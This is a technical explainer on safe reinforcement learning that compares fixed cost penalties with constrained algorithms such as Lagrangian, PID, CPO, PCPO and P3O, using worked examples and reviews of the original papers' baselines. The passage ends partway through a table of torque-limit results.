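# What experiments show about fixed reward penalties and constrained reinforcement learning

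## What is a fixed penalty being compared with?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes its situation, picks an action, and receives a reward, which is a number that measures how well the step served the task. The agent's rule for picking actions is called its policy. Over many thousands of steps, the training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. The agent will do dangerous things during training because it learns by trying actions, and it will keep doing them if they increase the total reward.

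A designer who wants to avoid this has two common remedies. One is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe event. The other is to leave the reward alone, set a limit on unsafe events, and use an algorithm designed to stay within it. Papers that introduce these constrained algorithms often report that the algorithms beat a fixed penalty. How much such a result means depends on which penalty the researchers chose and how hard they tried to make it work.

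### A robot, some goals and some hazards

Much of the evidence comes from simulated robots, such as those in Safety Gym, a benchmark suite that Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one of its tasks, a robot has to drive to a marked goal on the floor. When it arrives, a new goal appears somewhere else. The robot earns reward for reaching each goal, and a little for every move toward it. Other circles on the floor are hazards. The robot can drive through them, but every step it spends inside one adds 1 to a separate signal, the cost. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the simulator shuffles the layout before each one.

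The total reward in an episode is the return, and J_r(π) is the average return of policy π over many episodes. J_c(π) is the policy's average episode cost. The cost limit, d, is the largest average cost that the designer will accept, and a policy is feasible if its average cost is at or below d. Ray and colleagues set d at 25, which lets the robot spend 2.5% of its steps in hazards. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a newer and much faster suite of the same kind, uses the same limit.

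With these symbols the constrained problem fits on a line:

> maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

The textbook name for this is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. (Theoretical papers usually discount later rewards and costs, so that they count for less. Tomilin and colleagues define the problem that way and then report plain undiscounted totals.)

The fixed-penalty problem is just as short:

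> maximise J_r(π) − λJ_c(π)

The penalty weight λ is a constant that the designer picks before training. At λ = 0.1, ten steps in a hazard cancel one point of return. A fixed penalty is attractive in practice because it needs no new algorithm. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the value of a weighted sum of reward and cost equals the value of the reward plus the weighted value of the cost, provided both use the same discount factor. An ordinary algorithm can therefore work on the penalised problem if it receives r − λc at each step instead of r.

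But the formula no longer contains d, so a designer who wants an average cost of 25 has to find out by experiment which λ produces it. Ray and colleagues' main complaint about penalties is that no formula turns a safety requirement into the correct trade-off before training starts. If the penalty is too small, the agent will be unsafe, and if it is too severe, the agent may fail to learn anything. They add that a fixed trade-off doesn't account for how much damage the agent does while learning, even if the final policy is safe.

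The complaint is fair, but it assumes that the designer knows the limit d and not the penalty λ. A designer who knows how much reward a collision should subtract can set λ directly and would have to guess d. Safety requirements are more often stated as limits, though, and nearly all the experiments take d as given.

Constrained algorithms take the cost limit d as an input. Like a fixed penalty, Lagrangian methods put a weight on cost, called the multiplier, but they raise it during training when measured cost exceeds the limit and lower it when cost falls below. Trust-region and projection methods compute each update so that the new policy's predicted cost stays within the limit.

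### Three things called "the baseline"

A new algorithm needs something to beat, and the word "baseline" can cover three quite different opponents.

An ordinary algorithm trained on reward alone is an unconstrained baseline, equivalent to setting the penalty weight in the formula to zero. Ray and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, this way to show that the tasks are not trivially safe, so an agent that does well will tend to incur costs. Because nothing in the reward discouraged these agents from entering hazards, their results don't show what a penalty would have done.

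An untuned penalty is only a slightly fairer baseline. These experiments subtract λ times cost from the reward, but they use only one or two values of λ, chosen in advance. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026), which is mainly about a controller with formal safety guarantees, trained penalised agents at weights of 1 and 1,000. Results could differ a good deal at weights in between.

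Tuning the penalty means training at several weights, measuring the cost each one produces, and keeping the weight that gives the best return within the limit, all before running the final comparison. The final runs should use fresh seeds (a seed is the number that starts the random generator, and runs with different seeds show how much of a result is luck). The tuning budget is the number of training runs used to choose the settings, and it can be very small. *Physical-Risk-Aware Decentralized Agents for Constrained Vehicle Communications* (2026) describes tuning by a search over four coefficient settings, each trained for 250 episodes on a single seed, after which the winning setting stayed fixed for the whole evaluation.

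Tomilin and colleagues include two of these baselines. Their PPO ignores cost and serves as an unconstrained reference, while their PPOCost treats costs as negative rewards. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula for PPOCost as reward minus a fixed coefficient times cost, and notes that the strength of the penalty controls the trade-off between reward and cost. Claiming that a method is safer than PPO is therefore different from claiming that it is better than PPOCost, and the strength of the second claim still depends on how the coefficient was chosen.

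### Three policies and a limit of 20

A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the robot has only three policies and the cost limit is 20. Policy A is reckless, with a return of 10 and a cost of 60. Policy C is timid, never touching a hazard and earning a return of 3. Policy B falls between them. Its cost is exactly 20, so it is feasible, and it earns more than C. Suppose too that training always finds the policy with the highest penalised score.

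If B's return is 8, its score is 8 − 20λ, compared with 10 − 60λ for A and a constant 3 for C. B beats A when λ is above 0.05 and beats C when λ is below 0.25, so any weight between those values selects B. A designer who tries 0.01, 0.1 and 1 will find B at 0.1 and may see no problem with using a fixed penalty.

If B's return drops to 5.8, B is still the best feasible policy, but the range of weights that select it shrinks to between 0.105 and 0.14. The same grid has no weight in that range.

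| Penalty weight | Score of A | Score of B (return 5.8) | Score of C | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.4 | 5.6 | 3 | A |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3 | A |
| 0.12 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3 | B |
| 1 | −50 | −14.2 | 3 | C |

A penalty weight of 0.12 works well, and it is just above one that the designer tried. Without the row for 0.12, the table would make fixed penalties look ineffective. Two of the other three weights give an agent that exceeds the limit threefold, and the third gives an agent that hardly does the job. A constrained algorithm that found B would beat all three.

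If B's return falls further, to 5, no weight selects B, because λ would have to be above 0.125 for B to beat A and below 0.1 for B to beat C. But B is no longer the best answer, so the penalty has not missed it. A robot that tosses a weighted coin before each episode, following A one time in three and C otherwise, has an average cost of 20 and an average return of about 5.33, which is better than B. On a plot of return against cost, B is now below the straight line from C to A. The upper edge of such a plot, the best return achievable at each level of cost, is called the return–cost frontier, and B is no longer on it once mixtures count as policies.

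At λ = 7/60, or about 0.117, A, C and every mixture of them score exactly the same, so maximising the penalised score does not favour the right mixture over the reckless policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a cleaner example. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place, which it cannot occupy two steps running. If the weights on both regions are below 1, the agent scores best by ignoring the requirements and returning to the third place every other step. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that region for good. If both are exactly 1, all policies tie. Choosing at random between the two available moves solves the problem, but no pair of weights makes that policy the only best one. The paper's remedy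 is to keep updating the weights while the agent runs, so that it switches between policies and meets the requirements on average.

A designer might not want such a mixture, because under the coin toss one episode in three has a cost of 60. A limit on average cost allows this, but that is only one of the seven kinds of safety constraint that Wachi and colleagues list. Another requires total cost to stay within the limit with probability 1, and the coin toss would violate it.

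### What a failed grid is worth

On the grid of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, the designer sees A, A and C whether B's return is 5.8 or 5. A good weight exists if the return is 5.8 but not if it is 5, and the three runs cannot distinguish these cases. A failed grid is therefore weak evidence against fixed penalties, because it tests only the weights on the grid.

The outcome is A at a weight of 0.1 and C at 1, so if any weight selects B, it lies between them. Repeatedly halving that gap on a logarithmic scale means trying about 0.32, then 0.18, then 0.13. With B's return at 5.8, the last of these selects B, which brings the total to six training runs. A grid chosen in advance and fine enough to be sure of hitting the range, with each weight 1.3 times the one before, needs nineteen runs to get from 0.01 to 1. Real training is noisier than this. An unlucky seed can leave an agent with a bad policy at a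 good weight, and a designer may need several runs at each weight to notice.

A grid can also start too high. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a sweep of nine weights, from 0 to 1, on a penalty for stepping into lava. When the penalty was added directly to the reward, the smallest non-zero weight, 0.01, already brought lava visits close to their minimum. Any weights that produce intermediate behaviour must therefore lie between 0 and 0.01, where the grid had no points. Another version in the same experiment computed a learning signal for each objective separately and applied the weights afterwards. In that version, with a second penalty for battery use, the agent avoided lava less strictly at lava weights up to 0.5. The useful range of λ therefore depends on the training algorithm as well as the task, so a weight taken from another paper may be of little use.

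"Penalty" has another meaning in optimisation, where, as *CSPO* (2026) sets out, a penalty method penalises only cost above the limit. A fixed penalty in the sense used here applies to all cost, from the first unit. If the optimisation kind is applied to average cost in the example, B's penalty is zero, since its cost of 20 is not over the limit of 20. Among the three policies, B then scores highest at every weight above 0.05, 0.105 or 0.125, depending on its return, and C never overtakes it, however large the weight. The formula still contains d, so a policy gains no extra credit for being safer than required. (The vehicle study's penalty is also of this type, though it applies to the excess at each step.) According to *CSPO*, these methods often need large or problem-dependent coefficients, which can make training noisy and the agent too cautious.

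Theory offers fixed penalties some support. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that if rewards are bounded and some policy meets the limit with room to spare, there is a weight λ at which the best value of J_r − λ(J_c − d) equals the best return of any feasible policy. The proof allows policies of any form, and for neural networks the result holds only approximately. The equality can also fail when the model of the environment is uncertain, as an example in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows. The theorem doesn't give a way to find the right weight.

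Finding a good fixed penalty takes training runs, so the dispute between fixed penalties and constrained algorithms comes down to two empirical questions. The first is which method produces better policies, meaning higher return while satisfying the constraint, when both are reasonably well tuned. The second is which method takes less work to produce them, counting the runs spent choosing a constrained algorithm's own settings.

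## How does each method weigh cost against reward during training?

All the methods train in the same loop. The algorithm runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, estimates from the results which changes would raise return and which would raise cost, and then adjusts the policy slightly. The methods differ in how much weight they give cost in that calculation, and in whether the weight depends on the cost just measured.

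Suppose the algorithm is updating the robot's policy, which has only two settings, speed and steering. It estimates that one more unit of speed would add 3 to average return and 10 to average cost, while one more unit of steering would add 4 to return and nothing to cost. If x is the change in speed and y the change in steering, return should rise by 3x + 4y and cost by 10x. The cost limit d is 25.

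These estimates hold only near the current policy, so the update has to be small. In the example, x² + y² can be at most 1. TRPO instead limits the average KL divergence between the old and new policies, which measures how differently they choose actions. PPO clips its objective, so once an action's probability has changed by more than a set fraction, changing it further in the same direction no longer improves the objective.

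With cost ignored, the best update is x = 0.6 and y = 0.8. It adds 5 to return and 6 to cost.

### A weight that stays put

Training with a fixed penalty maximises 3x + 4y − λ(10x), which is (3 − 10λ)x + 4y. At λ = 0.1, speed rises by 0.45. At λ = 0.3, the reward from extra speed equals the penalty, so speed doesn't change. At λ = 1, speed falls by 0.87. These changes are the same whether the measured cost is 5 or 60.

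In the example, the rates never change, so cost would rise without limit at any weight λ below 0.3 and fall to zero at any weight above it. In real tasks, extra speed usually adds less return as the robot gets faster, so training tends to settle where one more unit of cost would add about λ to the return.

The penalty can be applied either to the reward at each step or when updating the policy. PPO and TRPO train a second network, the value function, to predict the total future reward from each situation. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than what the policy achieves on average from the same situation, and both algorithms make actions with positive advantages more likely. The simplest fixed penalty replaces the reward r with r − λc at every step and trains one value function on the result. The alternative trains separate value functions for reward and cost, computes an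 advantage from each, and combines them as A_r − λA_c when updating the policy.

Both approaches give the same update if λ is constant, the discount factor is shared and the predictions are perfect. This follows from an equality that Wachi and colleagues point out.

However, implementations often rescale advantages to a standard spread, and it then matters whether they do so before or after combining reward and cost. Suppose reward advantages have a standard deviation of 0.5 and cost advantages one of 5. If the algorithm rescales each before combining them, a λ of 1 is equivalent to a weight of only 0.1 in the original units. If the standard deviation of the cost advantages later shrinks to 1 because the agent has become safer, the equivalent weight rises to 0.5, a fivefold increase in the effective penalty with λ unchanged. Rescaling after the combination avoids this because it divides both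 parts by the same number.

A large weight λ can also make a plain gradient step too long. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) divides the objective by 1 + λ, which gives reward a share of 1/(1 + λ) and cost a share of λ/(1 + λ). The paper does this for a multiplier that changes during training, but the same correction makes sense for a fixed one. Without it, or some other bound on the update, a run at λ = 100 might fail because its steps are too large, and the result would look like evidence that the penalty was too severe.

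### A multiplier that follows the cost

A Lagrangian method uses the same penalised objective and adds one line after each batch:

> λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

Here η is the step size. If λ = 1, η = 0.035 and d = 25, a batch with an average cost of 60 raises the multiplier by 0.035 × (60 − 25), to 2.225. If the next batch has an average cost of 20, the multiplier falls by 0.035 × (25 − 20), to 2.05.

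The robot is now under its limit, but the multiplier on cost is still about twice what it was before the violation. At a steady cost of 20, the multiplier would take six more updates to return to 1. Large violations take longer to undo because cost can rise far above the limit but can't fall below zero. With these settings, the multiplier can fall by at most 0.875 per update. If the robot spent all 1,000 steps of every episode in a batch in hazards, the multiplier would rise by about 34, and it would take 39 batches with zero cost to reverse the increase.

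This delay can make cost swing above and below the limit. The table below applies the rule to the speed-and-steering example, starting from a cost of 22 and a multiplier of zero. The last two columns add a correction that the next part explains.

| Update | Measured cost, Lagrangian | Multiplier | Measured cost, with correction | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.0 | 0 | 22.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 28.0 | 0.11 | 28.0 | 0.20 |
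| 3 | 32.4 | 0.36 | 30.5 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 30.8 | 0.57 | 26.7 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 25.3 | 0.58 | 24.1 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 19.6 | 0.39 | 24.1 | 0.27 |
| 7 | 17.5 | 0.12 | 24.9 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 21.5 | 0.00 | 25.2 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 27.5 | 0.09 | 25.1 | 0.30 |

A weight of 0.3 would hold the robot's speed steady. The multiplier passes 0.3 at the third update but keeps rising because cost is well over the limit of 25. It peaks at the fifth update, when cost is almost exactly at the limit, and the excess weight drives cost down to 17.5. By then the multiplier is too low to hold speed steady, and the cycle starts again. Cost averages 25.0 from update 2 to update 8, although four of those seven policies exceed the limit. Depending on when training stops, the designer may get a robot that exceeds the limit or one that is more cautious than the limit requires.

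The multiplier is a running total of past violations, so the Lagrangian update is a form of integral control, as Stooke and colleagues point out. A badly tuned integral controller typically lags a quarter of a cycle behind the quantity it controls. They plot the same lag for a simulated four-legged robot whose cost and multiplier oscillated throughout training. Their mathematical account builds on work by Platt and Barr from 1988. Violations change the multiplier, and the multiplier changes the rate at which the policy changes, so a violation accelerates the policy as a stretched spring accelerates a weight. Curvature, including the diminishing return from extra speed, damps the oscillation. My example is linear throughout, so it has almost no damping and exaggerates the problem.

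Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, prove that their Lagrangian method converges if the value function learns fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest of all. This condition conflicts with quick correction because, as Stooke and colleagues observe, training with a slow multiplier produces many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. The proof also assumes, roughly, that an algorithm reducing cost can't get stuck at an unsafe policy, and it shows only that training ends at a feasible policy, not necessarily the best one.

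If η is zero, the multiplier stays at its starting value, and a Lagrangian method is the same as a fixed penalty with that weight. Even when η is positive, the multiplier may settle, and late training then looks much like training with a fixed penalty. Earlier training is different, because an agent that starts with a multiplier of zero can learn the task before cost has much weight.

Some versions update the multiplier using a network's prediction of discounted future cost instead of measured episode costs. *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a toolkit for simulated driving, takes this approach. It lets the algorithm reuse old experience, but errors in the prediction affect the multiplier.

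### Proportional and derivative terms

The correction in the table's last two columns comes from PID control, a standard engineering technique named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. Stooke and colleagues compute the multiplier as

> λ = max(0, K_P(J_c − d) + K_I·I + K_D·D)

The integral I is the running sum of J_c − d, and the algorithm keeps this sum from falling below zero. D is the rise in cost since an earlier batch, or zero if cost has fallen. The user chooses the constants K_P, K_I and K_D. If K_P and K_D are zero, this is the ordinary Lagrangian method, with K_I serving as η.

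The proportional term responds to the current violation and disappears as soon as the violation does. The table uses K_P = 0.03 and keeps the integral coefficient at 0.035. At the third update, cost is 5.5 over the limit, so the proportional term adds 0.17 to the multiplier. Two updates later, cost is under the limit and the term is slightly negative, which lowers the multiplier before the integral term has had time to fall. This damps the oscillation, as friction would in the spring analogy.

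The integral term is still necessary. When cost is steady at exactly 25, the proportional and derivative terms are both zero, but the robot needs a weight of 0.3 to stay there, which must come from the integral term's accumulated sum.

The derivative term can raise the multiplier before the robot exceeds its cost limit. Suppose cost had risen from 16 to 22 just before the first update in the table. With K_D = 0.03, the derivative term would be 0.18 and the proportional term −0.09, giving a multiplier of 0.09 while the robot was still under its limit. The derivative term is zero when cost falls, so it never slows a return to safety.

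Measured costs are noisy, so a controller that responds to every change also responds to noise. Stooke and colleagues therefore smooth the proportional and derivative signals and measure the rise in cost over 15 updates. The amount of smoothing and the 15-update window are also settings, though they are easier to overlook than the three coefficients.

Multiplying all rewards by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged, but the multiplier that produces it becomes ten times larger. The controller's coefficients must also be ten times larger for training to follow the same course. Tessler and colleagues list invariance to reward scale as an advantage of their method. That is reasonable for the solution, since the limit concerns only cost, but reward scale still affects how quickly training approaches that solution. To correct for this, Stooke and colleagues multiply the cost gradient by the ratio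 of the two gradients' lengths, so that reward and cost affect the policy update equally at λ = 1. A fixed penalty could use the same rescaling.

### Solving for the weight at each update

Constrained Policy Optimization, or CPO, has no multiplier to carry from one update to the next. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, put the limit inside the calculation of the update. If s is the change in the policy's parameters, the problem is

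> maximise g·s subject to (J_c − d) + b·s ≤ 0 and ½ s·Hs ≤ δ

The vectors g and b contain each parameter's estimated effect on reward and cost, respectively. These estimates are straight-line approximations, like the 3, 4 and 10 in the example. The matrix H converts parameter changes into an approximate KL divergence, and δ is the largest divergence allowed.

At a cost of 22 the robot has room for 3 more, so speed can rise by at most 0.3. CPO takes all of that and spends the rest of its permitted change on steering, which rises by 0.95. The solution has the form

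> s = (1/μ) H⁻¹(g − νb)

where μ sets the length of the step and ν is a weight on cost. A fixed penalty of the same size would have produced the same update. CPO's ν comes out at 0.17 here, and at the next update, with cost now at 25, it would be 0.3. If the estimates were perfect, cost would stay at the limit from then on, with none of the swings in the table above.

| Measured cost | CPO's weight on cost | CPO's change in speed and steering | PCPO's change in speed and steering |
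|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0.60, 0.80 | 0.60, 0.80 |
| 22 | 0.17 | 0.30, 0.95 | 0.30, 0.80 |
| 30 | 0.53 | −0.50, 0.87 | −0.50, 0.80 |
| 40 | recovery step | −1.00, 0.00 | −1.50, 0.80 |

When the robot's cost is 40, no permitted update can bring it back to 25, because even the largest cut in speed lowers it by only 10. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and reduces cost as fast as the bound on the update allows.

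Because the estimates are imperfect, CPO runs a line search after solving the problem, shrinking the step until the constraints appear to hold on the batch data. Achiam and colleagues also prove a bound on how far one exact update can exceed the limit, but it is very loose. With a discount factor of 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times a quantity that measures how much the new policy's actions change expected cost in the worst situation. If each unsafe step costs 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound is of little use unless that quantity is tiny. It also doesn't cover the straight-line approximation that CPO solves in practice.

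In most of their experiments, Achiam and colleagues add to the cost a learned estimate of the probability that the agent will soon enter an unsafe state. CPO then limits this higher total, which is meant to give an extra margin of safety.

The formulas limit discounted cost, but Safety Gym's limit of 25 applies to the undiscounted total for an episode. At a discount factor of 0.99, 25 unsafe steps per 1,000, spread evenly over a long episode, have a discounted cost of about 2.5. An implementation has to convert between the two or use undiscounted totals.

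### Step first, project afterwards

Projection-based Constrained Policy Optimization, or PCPO, splits the update in two. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, first take an ordinary TRPO step for reward alone. If the predicted cost of the result is over the limit, they move to the nearest policy whose predicted cost is not. With s₀ as the reward step, the final change is

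> s = s₀ − max(0, (b·s₀ + J_c − d) / (b·L⁻¹b)) L⁻¹b

The matrix L defines "nearest." The user can measure distance between parameters, by setting L to the identity matrix, or between the policies' action probabilities, by setting L to H. The fraction acts as a weight on cost, recomputed at each update, and is zero when the reward step already satisfies the cost constraint.

In the example, PCPO's reward step is always 0.6 in speed and 0.8 in steering. At a cost of 22, the projection cuts the speed change to 0.3 and leaves steering at 0.8. PCPO forgoes some reward here because it doesn't put the unused part of its permitted change into steering, as CPO can. *CSPO* describes the trade-off more generally, saying that CPO solves for reward and safety jointly, while PCPO has a simpler update that restores feasibility only after the reward step.

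At a cost of 40 the difference is larger. PCPO keeps the improvement in steering and cuts speed by 1.5. The total change is 1.7, which exceeds the bound of 1 because the bound applies only to the reward step. PCPO can therefore recover from a large violation without a separate recovery rule or a line search, but doing so takes the policy further from the region where the estimates are reliable, so Yang and colleagues' guarantees weaken as the starting violation grows.

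*On-Policy Algorithms*, from the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, lists CPO and PCPO as second-order algorithms because they use the curvature matrix H. FOCOPS and CUP are related first-order methods that avoid that computation. FOCOPS (First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space) first finds the best constrained policy, ignoring whether the network can represent it, and then fits the network to that policy by ordinary gradient steps. CUP, from *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022), updates the policy and then projects it back towards the feasible policies, as PCPO does.

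### A constant coefficient above the limit

Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization, or P3O, falls between a fixed penalty and a constrained algorithm. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, minimise

> L_R + κ·max(0, L_C)

L_R is PPO's usual clipped loss for reward. L_C is the predicted amount by which the new policy's cost exceeds the limit, also clipped and multiplied by a constant. The coefficient κ can stay the same throughout training, like λ in a fixed penalty, but it has no effect while predicted cost is under the limit.

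In principle, this makes the exact choice of κ matter less. At a cost of 22 in the example, any κ above 0.17 gives the same update as CPO, because raising speed beyond 0.3 adds more penalty than reward and lowering it below that has no benefit. A plain penalty of 1 would cut speed by 0.87 here. At a cost of 40, the P3O term is active for every permitted update, and with κ = 1 P3O makes the same 0.87 cut without needing a recovery rule.

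The value 0.17 is also CPO's ν, as expected from Zhang and colleagues' proof that the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions if κ is at least as large as the constrained problem's multiplier. The user doesn't know that multiplier in advance. A very large κ would probably exceed it, but the worst-case error from using data gathered by the old policy grows in proportion to κ. Zhang and colleagues suggest either starting with a small κ and multiplying it by a constant factor at each step, up to a cap, or normalising the advantages and keeping κ fixed.

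Exact Penalty Optimization, the new method in *SafeRL-Kit*, applies the same idea separately to each situation in its stored experience, penalising every one from which predicted future cost exceeds the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and two equally common situations have predicted costs of 0 and 0.2. Their average is at the limit, so a method that limits the average would apply no penalty, but Exact Penalty Optimization penalises the second. It therefore solves a stricter problem than CPO or P3O does with the same limit.

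Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that P3O's penalty starts only after a violation, which makes learning abrupt near the limit. The penalty does switch on suddenly, but the objection is slightly unfair because the penalty responds to predicted cost and can stop an update before any measured violation. Their variant, IP3O, replaces the sharp corner in the penalty with a smooth curve that gives a small bonus for being under the limit. The bonus levels off as cost falls, so the agent gains little by becoming ever more cautious.

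### What the user has to set

The settings below govern the trade-off between reward and cost. All the methods also need ordinary settings such as learning rates and a discount factor, and those with a separate value function for cost need a learning rate for it too. The bound δ in CPO and PCPO is also needed when a fixed penalty is trained with TRPO, so it isn't an extra setting in that comparison. A method with more settings isn't necessarily harder to tune, since some may work at their defaults on many tasks.

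| Method | Cost limit d in the formula? | Settings for the trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | No | Penalty weight λ; whether to apply it to rewards or advantages |
| Lagrangian | Yes | Starting multiplier; step size η |
| PID Lagrangian | Yes | K_P, K_I and K_D; smoothing of the proportional and derivative signals; interval for measuring the rise in cost |
| CPO | Yes | Bound δ on policy change; optional inflation of the cost |
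| PCPO | Yes | Bound δ on the reward step; distance measure for the projection |
| P3O | Yes | Coefficient κ, or a starting value, growth factor and cap |
| Exact Penalty Optimization | Yes, for each situation | Coefficient κ |
| IP3O | Yes | Penalty coefficient; size of the bonus below the limit |

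## What did the papers that introduced constrained algorithms find about fixed penalties?

The claim that constrained algorithms beat fixed penalties goes back to the papers that introduced CPO, PCPO and RCPO (Reward Constrained Policy Optimization, a Lagrangian method) between 2017 and 2020. All three papers compared their algorithm with a fixed penalty. This was a side comparison for CPO and PCPO, but the fixed penalty was RCPO's main baseline on simulated robots. None of the teams reported searching for the best penalty weight on each task. Two later studies, a reproduction and a paper on a new algorithm, made some of the same comparisons.

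### An ant on a circle

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two tasks. In Gather, a robot earns reward for collecting apples, and every bomb it touches adds 1 to its cost. In Circle, it earns reward for running around a wide circle, but only a strip through the middle is safe. They trained a point mass and a four-legged "ant" on both tasks, and a simple humanoid on Circle.

The fixed-penalty result comes from Ant-Circle. The circle has a radius of 10, the safe strip extends 3 to each side of the centre line, and no walls keep the ant inside the strip. At a steady speed, an ant running the full circle would spend about 81% of each lap outside the strip. To stay safe, the ant has to leave the circular path and cut across the circle, which earns less reward.

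Achiam and colleagues trained TRPO on this task with penalty weights of 1, 5 and 50. At a weight of 1, the ant earned a high reward but incurred a very high cost. At 5, it kept its cost low but never learned to earn reward. CPO, which computes its penalty weight at each update, earned reward while staying near the cost limit.

Raising the weight from 1 to 5 took the ant from unsafe to ineffective, so its behavior is sensitive to the weight. Any range of good weights between 1 and 5 must span less than a factor of five, but nobody tried a weight in between. As with policies A and C in the earlier three-policy example, a good weight might or might not lie in the gap. Runs at 2 and 3 would have been informative, and CPO's weights late in training would also have suggested a value to try.

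The penalty was also unusual because it applied to the shaped cost, C⁺, which is the ordinary cost plus the probability of danger within the next 20 steps, as predicted by CPO's model. An ant far outside the strip could incur a shaped cost of up to 2 per step, so a weight of 5 could subtract as much as 10 from its reward at each step. An ant still inside the strip was also penalized if the model expected it to leave. The model kept learning during training, so the penalty for a given move could change even though the weight didn't. CPO's limit applied to the same shaped cost, which makes the comparison fair in that respect, but weights of 1 and 5 would have different effects if applied to the ordinary cost.

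CPO received slightly more tuning than the penalised TRPO agent. Achiam and colleagues tried three values, 0.5, 0.92 and 1, for a setting that controls how far into the future CPO's estimates of cost advantages extend. At 1, the algorithm overestimated the effect of policy changes on cost and took unsafe steps. The penalised TRPO agent included cost in its reward, so it presumably used the single value chosen for rewards, 0.95. The extra tuning probably mattered little, since 0.92 worked nearly as well for CPO as the 0.5 they chose. The main learning curves for the ant average ten seeds, but the caption for the penalty curves doesn't give the number of seeds.

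### A multiplier that starts at 1,000

In the same paper, Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with primal-dual optimisation (PDO), a Lagrangian method with the same kind of trust-region update. They tried step sizes of 0.001 and 0.01 for the multiplier and reported results for 0.01, which did better. They ran five seeds for the point mass and ten for the other robots.

CPO held cost almost exactly at the limit in the two point-mass tasks and close to it in the other three, though it did much worse in later tests on Safety Gym. PDO usually ended with a feasible policy but was less reliable during training. In Ant-Circle, the ant stayed roughly within the limit until about update 350, when it learned to run and cost rose faster than PDO's multiplier could adjust.

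PDO's multiplier normally started at zero. In the point-mass tasks, Achiam and colleagues also tried starting it at 1,000, which kept the agent safe but could reduce its return substantially. They offer this as evidence that PDO is sensitive to the starting value, and argue that starting high and letting the multiplier come down isn't a general solution.

With these settings, though, the multiplier could fall only very slowly. Each update could lower it by at most the step size times the cost limit. In Point-Circle the limit was 5, so the multiplier could fall by at most 0.05 per update and would need at least 20,000 updates to get from 1,000 to zero. In Point-Gather the limit was 0.1, so it would need at least a million. After 1,000 updates, the multiplier would still be at least 950 in Point-Circle and 999 in Point-Gather.

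These runs were therefore close to using a fixed penalty of 1,000. They show that a huge penalty can hurt performance, but they provide very little evidence about a multiplier that starts moderately high or a fixed penalty of reasonable size.

### A fixed penalty of unknown size

Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on Circle, Gather and two traffic tasks. In Grid, the agent controls traffic lights, and in Bottleneck, it steers a group of autonomous vehicles through a merge. Their fixed-penalty baseline was PDO with a constant weight. They don't give the weight or explain how they chose it, and they show the baseline's results only for the point mass, with five runs per task.

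The fixed penalty came close to the cost limit and earned slightly more reward than PDO, whose multiplier adapted during training. Yang and colleagues still judged PCPO better than both. Their main objection to the fixed penalty was that finding a good weight takes a lot of engineering effort. This may reflect their own experience, but they don't report how many runs they used or which weights failed.

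Yang and colleagues also write that PCPO needs no hyperparameter tuning, but their own results make this hard to accept. The user has to choose a distance measure for the projection, and they tested two. Measuring distance between parameters generally kept the agent closer to the limit, while measuring it between action probabilities improved reward more steadily. In Grid, the action-probability version had more violations than TRPO, which ignores the constraint altogether. They traced the problem to an inaccurate calculation of the update direction, and running that calculation for 20 iterations instead of 10 reduced the violations.

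The paper's main result is that PCPO averaged more than 3.5 times less constraint violation and about 15% more reward than existing methods. The main comparison was with CPO, which accumulated 66 times as much violation as PCPO during training in Point-Circle, and 15 times as much in Point-Gather, for the same improvement in reward.

This result is surprising because CPO had followed the limit almost exactly in the same two tasks. Yang and colleagues measured violations accumulated over training, which counts the early policies as well as the final one. They also left out the shaped cost, although Point-Gather had never used it, and set the bound on policy change to 0.0001, a hundredth of the earlier value. CPO's recovery steps scale with the square root of that bound, so they were about ten times shorter. The smaller bound applied to every algorithm, but it doesn't restrict PCPO's projection,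 so it probably hurt CPO more when the starting policy was over the limit.

### Six robots and a torque limit

The most detailed early test of fixed penalties came from Tessler and colleagues. They wanted to extend the life of a robot's motors, so they set a limit of 25% on the average torque applied to each motor. They trained six robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, for a million steps each. The ordinary algorithm was PPO, which they tested with penalty weights of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100 on every robot. They don't state the number of seeds.

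Each cell below gives the return followed by the average torque.

| Robot | Weight 0 | Weight 0.00001 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 100 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 94; 30.4% | 65; 37.4% | 16.5; 32.8% | 12; 2.4% | 73; 24.0% |
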